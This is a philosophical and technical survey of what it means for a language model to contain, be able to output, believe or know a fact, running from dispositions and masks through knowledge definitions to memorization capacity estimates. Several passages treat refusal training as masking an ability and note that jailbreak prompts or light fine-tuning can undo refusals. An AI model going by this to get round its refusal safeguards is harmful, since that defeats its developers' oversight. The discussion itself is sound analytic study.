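Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that a disposition can't have a built-in fink or mask. Suppose that Lewis's sorcerer enchants the glass itself, giving it a built-in property that would change its structure if anything struck it. It seems natural to say that this glass is no longer fragile. They make the same point about masks with two milk drinkers. Joon's body doesn't produce lactase, the enzyme that digests lactose, so Joon adds some to each drink. Joon is still lactose intolerant, but the added enzyme masks the intolerance. Jim's body makes its own lactase,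 and nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant but has a built-in mask.

Whether a disposition is present can depend on which object we are considering. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with a mechanism that drops boron rods into it when the radiation rises. The uranium is disposed to melt down, but the system of uranium, rods and mechanism is not. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, goes further and uses immunity to intrinsic finks to separate dispositions from other properties. Choi illustrates the contrast with a triangle that has a built-in tendency to become a rectangle as soon as anyone starts counting its corners, but is still a triangle until then.

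If this view is right, a model whose weights made it refuse under all conditions would not be disposed to give out the phone number, whatever else its weights contained. Choi adds a practical reason for this view. Suppose scientists found that every grain of rice contains a lethal compound and its antidote, and that the two can't be separated under normal circumstances. People call things poisonous to warn each other, and it would be odd to warn people about rice that is still safe to eat.

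Lewis, by contrast, accepted that a glass could be disposed to break when struck and also disposed not to, with the second disposition finking the first. Ashwell (2010) argues that anyone who believes in finks and masks, or who thinks that typical dispositions are intrinsic, should accept intrinsic finks and masks. For example, people can safely swallow a poisonous berry whole if its skin is indigestible. Peeling the berry seems to expose a poison that was already there rather than make the berry poisonous.

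A variation on the sorcerer's glass shows the link with intrinsic dispositions. Suppose two glasses have the same built-in protective enchantment, but a rival sorcerer stands next to one of them, ready to disable the enchantment if anything strikes that glass. Only that glass would break if struck. If a built-in safeguard removes fragility only when it would work, then whether one of these identical glasses is fragile depends on who is standing nearby. The same thing could happen with two copies of a model that have the same weights, if one is in the hands of a user who has a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round refusals.

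Opponents can reply that this makes it too easy to posit intrinsic masks. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) describes Choi's version of this reply. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes metals rust, but its first contact with oxygen forms a dense skin that protects the rest. Should we say that aluminium is disposed to rust and masks its own disposition? Are healthy birds disposed to fall out of the sky? Kittle suggests that "disposed to fall" doesn't specify a single disposition until we add the circumstances. A bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, and also at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres. A thing can have two opposed dispositions in the same circumstances only if at least one of them is weak. A boy playing football might count as disposed to score if he scores on 30% of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it on 20%, but a bird that flies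 in 90% of cases can't also fall in most of them.

Kittle's suggestion settles many of the cases involving models. Both sides can agree that a model is disposed to refuse a plain request and to comply when the same request follows a certain preamble. They still disagree about a model that refuses under every prompt and would give the answer only if someone altered its weights.

One proposed test for an intrinsic mask is whether we could remove the safeguard without adding anything to the object. Aluminium fails this test because a metal that didn't form the protective skin would be a different substance. For a model, the corresponding test is whether someone can remove the refusal with a change that carries no information about the answer. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to specify. If a developer fine-tunes the model on cheerful replies to cooking questions, and it then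 gives the right number at the first attempt, those bits almost certainly came from the original weights. This shows that the original model contained the number, though Handfield and Bird could still deny that it was *disposed* to reveal it.

### Harding and Sharadin's account of what a model can do

People who test models usually talk about capabilities instead of dispositions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to capabilities. They identify the model with its weights and architecture. They treat everything else that affects a response as background conditions, including how text is split into tokens, the sampling method, the prompt's wording and any output filter.

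A single failure proves little on this view, because a model may do badly under one set of conditions and well under another. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most practitioners therefore say, roughly, that a model can do a task if there are *some* background conditions under which it reliably succeeds. They think this definition is too permissive. Their example is Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be sorting battered vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be battered.

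A model can also give a correct answer without working it out. If a user tells it to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, it will give the correct sum. If the user instead tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, it may give 57 by luck.

To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition. For convenience, they say a model is "trying" to do a task when its output is best explained by its being directed at that task, but they don't claim that models have intentions. On their account, a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions when it tries. An attempt can fail, so a model that answers 56 may still have been trying to add.

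They also propose testing for attempts by altering the prompt. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. If the model is adding 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should produce 58, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should make no difference. The model told to output 57 fails because it also outputs 57 for 24 + 34. The model told to pick a random number fails because a harmless rewording is likely to produce a new number.

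A full evaluation involves asking the model many questions under several sets of background conditions, discarding the outputs that don't count as attempts, and checking how often the rest are correct. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably on its attempts under at least one set of conditions. Fewer attempts give weaker evidence. How reliable the model has to be depends on the task, and for something like hate speech a single success may be cause for concern.

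The test needs some adjustment for facts. Memorised answers count against a claim that a model can add, but memory is what we are testing when we ask whether it can name the Boardwalk. Here we need to rule out that the model might answer "the Boardwalk" whenever someone asks about a Manchester band's first gig. Asking about a Manchester band that played its first gig elsewhere would expose this, and rewording the question about Oasis would show whether the correct answer is stable. Harding and Sharadin concede that for very narrow abilities almost any change to the prompt may matter to the task, and that it can be unclear how much rewording it takes before a question is no longer covered by what the model memorised. They also accept that behaviour may never show which explanation of an output is best, and that testers may have to look inside the model.

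On Harding and Sharadin's account, a perfect filter that stops every harmful output masks the model's ability. The model alone keeps the ability, but the system made up of model and filter lacks it, much as with the uranium and its safety mechanism. Refusal training is not quite the same, because it changes the weights, so they count the result as a new model. They argue that the new model usually has the same abilities as the old one and simply tries to use the harmful ones less often. Their evidence, from 2023 and earlier, is that refusal training changes the model little compared with the training before it, and that suitable prompts or a little further fine-tuning can undo its effect.

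### A model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin consider a case in which the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. They think we would want to say that training had removed the ability. But their definition may imply that the model still has it, because it may be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They aren't sure that this conditional is definitely true or false, given how thin their notion of trying is.

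The evaluation procedure also doesn't settle whether a model perfectly trained to avoid hate speech still has the ability to produce it. The procedure discards every output that isn't an attempt, and this model makes no attempts. If a model with no attempts counts as succeeding on all of them, this model passes, but a program that picks every token at random and never attempts anything would then count as having every ability. If we require at least some attempts, the perfectly trained model fails, and so does any model that never learned to produce hate speech.

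Conditional analyses of ability have long faced this problem. Someone might be able to dance well, yet fail when they try because trying makes them nervous. Harding and Sharadin mention an amendment, proposed by philosophers for human abilities, that would handle such cases. An agent is able to do something if some action is practically available to it such that, if it tried to perform *that* action, it would typically do the thing in question. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. A perfectly trained model gives almost no probability to any text that counts as attempting hate speech, or as a roundabout way of producing it, so it lacks the ability.

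That is the result they wanted, but the amended account also treats some importantly different models alike. Two models might never output a certain phone number under any prompt, one because it never encountered the number and the other because it learned the number in pretraining and then learned to refuse. The amended account doesn't distinguish them because it depends on the probability of outputs, and both models give the number almost none. Yet the cooking-question fine-tuning described above might lead the second model to output the number, while the first could do so only by chance. Harding and Sharadin say that if a model acquires an ability after very little fine-tuning, this is indirect evidence that it had the ability before. For the second model, this would be evidence of an ability that it lacks under the amended definition.

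The simplest solution is to use separate words for being able to output information and containing it. For someone who can only send it prompts, the second model is unable to output the number. Its weights still contain the number, because they would save someone who can alter them most of the 33 bits needed to specify it. Harding and Sharadin define only ability, with or without the amendment. When a model makes too few attempts to judge, they suggest defining success by its internal states instead of its outputs. A test of that kind could tell the two models apart.

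## When stored information counts as knowledge

A large public library probably has a book that records where Oasis first played, but the library doesn't know where they played. We readily say that texts contain knowledge, as Broersen (2025) notes in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, but only a text's author commits to a claim or hesitates over one. Likewise, a model needs more than a phone number stored in its weights before we can say it knows the number.

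Quick access alone doesn't seem to turn stored information into knowledge. Suppose the library hires a librarian who can find the right page within seconds. If one book says that Oasis started in Manchester and another says Liverpool, the answer visitors get depends on which book the librarian picks up, and the library can hold both claims indefinitely. Someone who *believed* that the band started in Manchester would think the second book was wrong, and wouldn't go to Liverpool to photograph the club. Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it, so a large part of the question is what belief adds to storage.

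### Stored contents and patterns of response

On the representational view, a belief is content stored in the believer that plays the right causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then thinks about other things for several days. Kai remembers the fact while watching a video about molluscs, and the stored content helps cause Kai to mention it.

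Jerry Fodor held that people think in an internal language with its own sentences. On his view, a stored sentence counts as a belief only if it is ready for use in reasoning and planning wherever it is relevant. A robot with the sentence "water is H2O" in its memory has the belief only if it is disposed to retrieve the sentence when, for example, someone asks which elements water consists of. Fred Dretske held that a system has beliefs only if it has an integrated set of representations, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards deeper water, away from oxygen that is toxic to them. On his theory the magnets represent the direction of safe water, because indicating it is their function, but he denied that the bacteria have beliefs because they lack such a set.

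The contents don't have to be stored as sentences. Some representationalists think that we store beliefs more like maps, on which moving one mountain changes its distance from everything else. Others suggest that networks of weighted connections represent things in a form unlike language. So a network could represent the club even though nobody can find the word "Boardwalk" in a list of its weights.

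The dispositional view explains belief in terms of what the believer does. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes Gilbert Ryle's account of believing that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. For Ryle, this belief is a disposition to do "things of lots of different kinds", such as telling people that the ice is thin, agreeing when they say so, and skating warily. On this view, what goes on in the skater's head matters only because it produces this pattern of behavior.

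In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) adds experiences and thoughts to the pattern. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to offer one to a thirsty guest (a behavioural disposition), to feel surprised on finding none (a phenomenal one), and to conclude that there is beer in the house (a cognitive one). No single disposition is necessary or sufficient alone. A person with all of them has the belief and a person with none lacks it, but for many people in between, neither a plain yes nor a plain no is right.

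People can also believe something without showing it, like a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Joe, who is so stingy with his beer that he won't admit to having any. Joe still believes the beer is there, because he hides it only in a narrow range of circumstances and will head for the fridge when his guests have gone. If he denied having beer without such a reason, we would expect him to act in other ways too like someone who lacked the belief. A rough test of whether a belief is masked is therefore whether the rest of the person's behavior still fits it.

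Representationalists and dispositionalists can disagree about Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes an American tax lawyer and follows football, but whose internal workings nobody knows. A dispositionalist would say he believes a field goal is worth three points, whereas a strict representationalist can't be sure until somebody looks inside his head.

Schwitzgebel applies his view to language models in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He thinks that full belief involves conscious experience, so he proposes a variant of the word, marked with an asterisk, that leaves experience out. A model has this starred belief that Paris is the capital of France if it:

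- consistently says so when asked;
- often says so when the fact bears on something else it is writing;
- rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter;
- keeps all this up unless it meets contrary evidence.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a new Anthropic model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and ended with cobalt, which is correct. Schwitzgebel concluded that models of that time might have starred beliefs about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but probably not about the relative positions of elements. Models have improved a great deal since, so the example is out of date. His more lasting point is that no sharp line separates the facts a model reports consistently from those it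 doesn't, and that where we draw the line should depend on why we are asking.

### Content that no line of code states

In the 1970s the designer of a chess program complained to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet no line of the program's code contained anything equivalent to "get the queen out early", and the habit came from how the program's parts worked together.

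Dennett later distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit content. If a chess program has a line that gives a queen nine points and another that gives a rook five, those values are explicit. The queen's greater worth is implicit, since it follows from those values. The preference for early queen moves is tacit, meaning that it is built into how the program operates without being stated in or implied by any formula.

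Fodor's theory doesn't count the chess program's preference for bringing out its queen as a belief, because no stored sentence plays the required causal role. A dispositionalist would ask how many of the dispositions associated with that belief the program has. It brings its queen out, but it doesn't recommend this to other players, and it would keep doing it even after losing the queen in a hundred games. Bringing out the queen is only one of the many kinds of response Ryle describes, and is probably not enough for a belief.

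A language model's weights contain no formulas that state facts, so almost everything in them looks tacit. We therefore need a way to distinguish tacit knowledge from separate habits that happen to produce the same responses. Gareth Evans imagined a speaker who understands exactly 100 sentences, formed from 10 names and 10 predicates. The speaker might have learned 100 separate meanings, or the meanings of 20 words and a rule for combining them. Either would produce the same responses to the 100 sentences. But if the speaker knows the words, damage to whatever stores one name should make the speaker stop understanding all 10 sentences that contain it, while still understanding the other 90.

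Martin Davies developed this idea into a definition of tacit knowledge, which requires a single internal state that causes all the responses the knowledge is supposed to explain. He doubted that neural networks have such states, but Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. For the Oasis fact, this definition requires that a model use one shared state both to complete the article's sentence and to answer questions about the gig, rather than having learned each response separately. Outputs alone may not show whether it does, so a researcher would have to alter the internal state and see which responses change together.

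### Knowing a fact and working it out

Most adults have never considered whether 245 + 382 = 627, but would agree after a few seconds. Robert Audi's 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* gives a reason to think they didn't already believe it. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has and only needs to bring to mind, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that the person doesn't yet have. Adults can add, and they form the belief about this sum when they work it out.

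The boundary between storing information and knowing it isn't always clear. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". Most people have to think, although they have known for years how to spell "dreamt". If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have replied that they already knew that. Elga and Rayo think solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose, while others would say the solver has learned something new.

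They also repeat an analogy from Rohit Parikh. Some people who order a book care only that it arrives soon, not whether the seller took it from a warehouse or printed it that morning. Similarly, someone who wants to predict a model's answer may not care whether the model stored the fact or worked it out.

Whether a model has stored a fact or infers it from others matters especially to someone who wants to remove information from the model. Nothing else in ordinary training text implies that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, so a model that reliably names the club has almost certainly stored that fact. But a model can infer that Oasis first played in Manchester if it knows that they first played at the Boardwalk and that the club was in Manchester. Even if a developer erased the Manchester debut wherever it was stored, the model could infer it again as long as it kept the other two facts.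 Response speed can't always be used to distinguish recall from inference, because a network may be able to combine two facts within one forward pass.

### Information available for some purposes and not others

Before people could search for phone numbers online, hackers valued reverse phone books, which list the same entries as an ordinary phone book but sort them by number. A hacker who had someone's number could look up the name, call, and use the name to gain the person's trust. The ordinary book contained the name too, but finding it would have meant checking hundreds of pages.

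Elga and Rayo argue that human memory often works like this. In their example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she lives in 23-H. But when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and says that he knows the name, but can't produce it. If we say simply that Jack believes she lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

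Their solution is an access table, which lists the situations a person might be in and the information available to the person in each. We can draw up the same kind of table for a model that has trouble with the Oasis fact:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Continuing the article up to the club's name | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
| Answering where Oasis played its first gig | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, in some wordings |
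| Answering which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk | Nothing relevant |

The rows can even conflict. To turn right, a cyclist typically starts by steering left. Every competent cyclist uses this information on the road, but when explaining how to turn right, most say they start by steering right. Similarly, a model might complete the article with "Boardwalk" but, when asked directly, name another club in a confident tone.

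Elga and Rayo think we should ascribe a belief only if the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief, so appearing in one row is not sufficient. This is close to Schwitzgebel's test. A model that named the club where Oasis first played only when continuing the article would not meet Elga and Rayo's standard, because it would have succeeded with only one fixed wording. It would be a much better candidate for knowing the answer if all three rows were filled in. Jack is somewhere in between, since he would probably recognise his neighbour's name if he heard it.

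A table with a separate row for each prompt would describe the model perfectly but wouldn't explain its behaviour. Elga and Rayo therefore want rows narrow enough to capture the differences in behaviour and broad enough to show a pattern in them. They leave open what causes the pattern. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing a chess player who misses a move that leads to an easy checkmate, agrees that the player has the information but fails to access it. However, he thinks that picturing the information as stored in separate fragments is a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also presents an alternative to fragmentation as an explanation of limited access. We can fill in the table for a model without knowing whether it stores several copies of the fact or one copy that only some prompts can reach.

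### Definitions of knowledge for language models

Even a firm belief is not yet knowledge, since it may be false, or true by luck. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on a language model. They say that a model believes a statement p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as other cities that might be the capital of Germany. Their most demanding definition, based on the work of Crispin Sartwell, is:

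M knows p if and only if p is true, M believes p and everything that p implies, and M believes nothing that implies that p is false

Taken literally, this sets an impossible standard. Nobody would count as knowing the axioms of arithmetic, because those axioms imply theorems that no one has ever thought of. A definition they draw from J. L. Austin requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right. In their example, we might hesitate to say that a model knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami.

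Two of the other definitions concern how the model reaches its answer. One requires a justification, which might mean that the model can cite sources or that researchers can trace the answer to the training text. The other requires intellectual virtue, meaning the model must reach the answer only because it aims at the truth. This is hard to test, but researchers can at least discard facts that the model gets right even when the crucial part of the prompt is missing, because it must be guessing those.

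The remaining definition comes from Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is basic and can't be broken down into belief plus other conditions. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", which they then have to define. If the bank is the entire model, the model knows whatever it outputs, including falsehoods. That reading drops an essential part of Williamson's view, that only truths can be known.

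In a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, the two groups favoured different definitions of knowledge. Respondents also disagreed about when a language model can be said to know something. Some arguments about whether models know things may therefore be about the meaning of "know".

The choice of definition also affects measurements. Much of the research on what models know uses fill-in-the-blank sentences and counts a fact as known if the model completes one sentence correctly. But a model may fill in Berlin after "The capital of Germany is" and Hamburg when the sentence is reworded. By the one-sentence standard, the model that can only finish the article about Oasis knows where the band first played, but by the stricter standard of Calderon and colleagues, it doesn't. Their standard is closer to Austin's definition, though it covers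 only rewordings and reversals of a fact, not the fact's wider consequences.

The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul classify a model's knowledge by how the model acquired it and what it is connected to. They say language models have "instrumental" knowledge, which comes from using next-word prediction as an instrument. People ordinarily have "worldly" knowledge, which draws on a structured model of things in the world and how they affect each other. In their view, a language model can also have some worldly knowledge, to the extent that such structure helps with its tasks. A model that could only complete the article's sentence would have very little worldly knowledge, but it would have more if it could also place the club in a city and the gig in the band's career.

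### A fact that only a classifier can recover

Suppose that no prompt gets a model to connect Oasis with the Boardwalk, the club where the band first played. A researcher records the model's hidden states while it reads true and false sentences about where other bands first played, and trains a classifier on those states to tell the true sentences from the false ones. The classifier then rates the Boardwalk above every other club as the place where Oasis first played. Since the classifier learned only from sentences about other bands, the information about Oasis very probably came from the model. This leaves open whether the model knows the fact.

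A representationalist would want to know what the hidden state does. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for a belief in a language model. Such representations should be true where we would expect the model to be right, be consistent with one another, occur across different subjects, and help to produce the model's output. A classifier's success is evidence about accuracy, but not about whether the model uses the representation. Further tests could cover consistency and range. To test use, a researcher could alter the hidden state. If no output ever changed, the fact would be stored but unused. If the model began to give different hints when acting as quizmaster, the fact would have a causal role even though the model never stated it.

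Broersen doubts that chatbots use even the knowledge they display. He is willing to call their correct answers knowledge, for practical purposes, but he argues that this knowledge doesn't guide their conversation and that no amount of further training of the same kind will change that. His argument is based on how models learn to predict text. Researchers can test whether it holds for a particular model and fact, for example by checking whether a model that states a fact also relies on it later in the conversation.

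Friedman and Duede give other reasons for caution about classifiers. A classifier that seems to detect truth may be detecting what experts widely believe, since the two give almost the same labels. A classifier may also fail to distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as settled for a practical purpose. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent during a trial without believing it. We can tell whether the lawyer believes it or only accepts it by changing the evidence or the stakes and seeing whether the lawyer's position changes, but current classifiers are too coarse for this kind of test. A classifier also can't easily show that a belief is fragmented, because that takes observation across many situations.

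They conclude that research on models' mental states should start by observing behaviour while varying the prompts, the tools available, the amount of earlier conversation the model can see, and the training. In a comparison borrowed from neuroscience, they say that a scientist who studied an ostrich feather by itself would never discover flight. This is a good argument against treating a classifier's success as proof of belief. It is less persuasive for facts that a model withholds or has learned to refuse to state, because the model may behave just like one that never encountered them in every situation anyone thinks to try.

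A dispositionalist would say that the model in this example doesn't believe that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, even in Schwitzgebel's starred sense. Schwitzgebel holds that internal architecture matters only for the dispositions it supports, and here it supports none of the relevant ones. The model isn't like Joe, who talks about his beer once the guests leave. Audi's distinction doesn't help either, because the model isn't ready to recall the fact or work it out. Davies's definition requires a shared internal state that causes correct responses, and the model gives no correct responses.

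Elga and Rayo's access table has no row for the classifier, because each row describes a situation in which the agent itself has to act. The classifier lets the researcher, rather than the agent, answer the question. In effect, the researcher has used a phone book to make a reverse phone book, which the agent does not have.

Stored information can more easily count as knowledge under Fierro and colleagues' definitions, because they depend on the model's confidence and don't say exactly how to measure it. If a classifier's rating counts as the model's confidence, the model believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, and might even know it. Gekhman and colleagues similarly use a classifier to measure hidden knowledge. Most of the philosophers discussed here would call this only information until someone showed that the model could use it.

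## How many bits a model's weights hold

Researchers can estimate how much information a model's weights hold, whether or not that information amounts to knowledge. Their estimates rely on the fact that any program that predicts text can also compress it.

### Compressing text with a model

Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other the name of the club where Oasis first played. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, lets the sender use the model's output distribution to shorten the message. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) describes the procedure and applies it to large models.

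The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. If the model gives "Board" a probability of 1/8, its share might run from 0.5 to 0.625. The sender then divides this share among the tokens that could follow "Board". If "walk" has a probability of 1/2 and is placed first, its share runs from 0.5 to 0.5625. In binary, every number in that range begins 0.1000 and no number outside it does, so the sender transmits the four digits 1000. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and finds that 0.1000 falls in the share for "Board" and then in the share for "walk".

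The message is 4 bits long, which is exactly the name's code length. The shares rarely match binary fractions this exactly, but the mismatch adds only a bit or two to a whole text, however long it is. The compressed size of a passage is therefore practically the same as its code length.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. But decompressing the text also requires the model's weights, which take up 14 GB at two bytes each. With the weights included, the compressed version is 14 times as large as the original.

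A short code length doesn't by itself show that a model has stored a passage. Chinchilla, a model that Google DeepMind trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It most likely did this by picking up the patterns in each patch while processing it, not by having stored the pictures.

To show that a model's weights contain information about a passage, we need to show that the model can encode the passage in fewer bits than a model without that information could. A large saving is hard to explain by luck, for much the same reason that very few random strings have programs much shorter than themselves.

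### Separating memorization from generalization

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true distribution, and a model can shorten a sentence's code length either by storing the sentence or by learning English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two. They use "generalization" for what a model contains about the process that generated its training data, and "unintended memorization" for what it contains about the particular dataset. If X is the dataset, W the trained weights and R the true process, their definitions are:

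total memorization = H(X) − H(X | W)

unintended memorization = H(X | R) − H(X | R, W)

generalization = total memorization − unintended memorization

The first line is Shannon's mutual information. The second measures how much the weights help someone who already knows everything about the process, such as how English works, but hasn't seen the dataset.

These quantities are averages over possible datasets. To measure one model and one passage, Morris and colleagues replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, which they approximate by code lengths. A reference model stands in for the true process. For their experiments on text, this is a larger model trained on the full data distribution. If L_r(x) is the code length of a passage x under the reference model and L_w(x) is its code length under the model they are measuring, then

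unintended memorization of x ≈ L_r(x) − min(L_r(x), L_w(x))

The minimum is there because someone who has both models can use whichever gives the shorter code. If the reference model needs 25 bits for the name of the club and the other model needs 4, the result is 21 bits. If the other model needs 30, the result is zero.

Measured unintended memorization depends on the choice of reference model. If the reference model was also trained on text about the gig, it may need only 4 bits to encode the name, and the measurement is then zero even though both models contain the fact. Unintended memorization is therefore a better measure of whether a model has stored something specific to its own training data than of whether its weights contain a given fact.

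Morris and colleagues also prove that if the passages are independent, the amounts for the separate passages can't add up to more than the amount for the whole dataset, which can't exceed the information content of the weights. The sum can be lower than the amount for the whole dataset because weights may contain information about passages only jointly. For example, weights that recorded only whether two coin tosses matched would contain one bit about the pair but no information about either toss alone.

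### Training on random tokens

Random data removes the need for a reference model because it has no patterns to generalize. Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method with sequences of 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so each sequence takes 704. If a sequence can be encoded in only 200 bits using a trained model, the model's weights must contain about 504 bits about that sequence. As a check, Tan and colleagues tested their models on 1,024 random sequences that were not in the training set and found less than 0.25 bits of apparent memorization per sequence.

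Morris and colleagues measured a model's capacity by training it on larger and larger datasets. A model can memorize a small dataset completely, but once the dataset is large enough, the total number of memorized bits stops rising. For models in the style of OpenAI's GPT series, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How much can language models memorize?*, a revised version of the paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, keeps that estimate.

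The study covers hundreds of models, ranging from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters according to its abstract, but the capacity estimate comes from models with at most 20 million. The study used the 1.5-billion-parameter models to test predictions about membership inference, which is determining whether a particular passage was in the training data.

Doubling the storage for each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the models' measured capacity by only 9%, from an average of 3.51 bits per parameter to 3.83.

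When models were trained on ordinary text, unintended memorization rose as the training data grew, until the model's capacity was full. With still more data it fell, as the models began to generalize. This makes sense because learning a pattern saves bits on every passage where it occurs. A model that has no room for every passage can therefore reduce its average code length more by learning patterns than by storing individual passages.

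At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues estimate that the 15 trillion tokens of training text for one such model take up about 7 TB, nearly 2,000 times as much. Their estimate seems too low, since it allows less than half a byte per token. At a more typical four bytes per token, the text would take up 60 TB, and compressing it as well as Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia would still leave more than 5 TB. By any of these estimates, the weights can't contain more than a small part of the training text word for word.

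That small part could still include a great deal. A phone number takes about 33 bits, so 28.8 billion bits could hold roughly 870 million of them. A capacity estimate rules out a complete copy of the training text, but it doesn't show whether any particular number or passage is in the weights. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, from 20 million parameters to 8 billion.

### Two bits per parameter for facts

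Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found a lower figure using facts instead of random tokens. For their main experiment, they invented up to 10 million people and gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A program then wrote English biographies of them, varying the order and wording of the sentences. One begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

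There are about 2 × 10^14 possible combinations of these facts, so the facts about one person amount to log₂(2 × 10^14), or about 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the model's code lengths only for the tokens that carry a name or a fact. Words such as "received mentorship and guidance from" don't count, because they are part of a stock sentence. With N people, N₀ possible names and S₀ possible combinations of facts, the number of bits learned is

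N · (log₂ N₀ − L_name) + N · (log₂ S₀ − L_facts)

where L_name and L_facts are the average code lengths, in bits, of a person's name and facts. Even a perfect model can't know whose biography comes next, so with 10 million people drawn from 160 million possible names, it can save only 4 bits on each name.

Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a fully trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which by their rough estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

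The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The figure of 3.6 covers everything a model stores about data made up entirely of random tokens. The figure of 2 covers only the facts, but a model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and connect each name with facts that appear in different places and wordings. Its weights may hold other information that the formula doesn't count.

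A higher count doesn't mean a model can recall more, either. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single fixed biography, the capacity was only slightly below the usual 2 bits. Yet in their earlier work, models trained on such text could answer hardly any questions about the people in it.

Facts are harder to learn from real training text than from these biographies. In another experiment, seven out of every eight training tokens came from useless text, and each fact appeared 100 times. The models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Marking the useful passages with a special token, as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half. A model may therefore lack a rare fact, such as the venue of the Oasis gig, even when it has more than enough capacity to store it.

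### Later estimates

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier estimates were too low because the networks had received too little training and tuning. They trained small networks on random facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". They searched widely for good training settings and showed the networks each fact up to 40,000 times. The hidden-state width a network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts it memorized. They concluded that large models may be able to hold substantially more than earlier estimates suggest.

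That conclusion depends on which parameters we count. Each network also has an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every subject, relation and object, so it grows with the dataset. In the largest experiment, with 49,920 facts, the table contained 99% of the parameters. The facts amounted to about 700,000 bits. The other 4,617 parameters, at 32 bits each, could have held at most 148,000 bits, so the table must have stored most of the information. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, so their extra training and tuning produced roughly the same figure that Allen-Zhu and Li had found.

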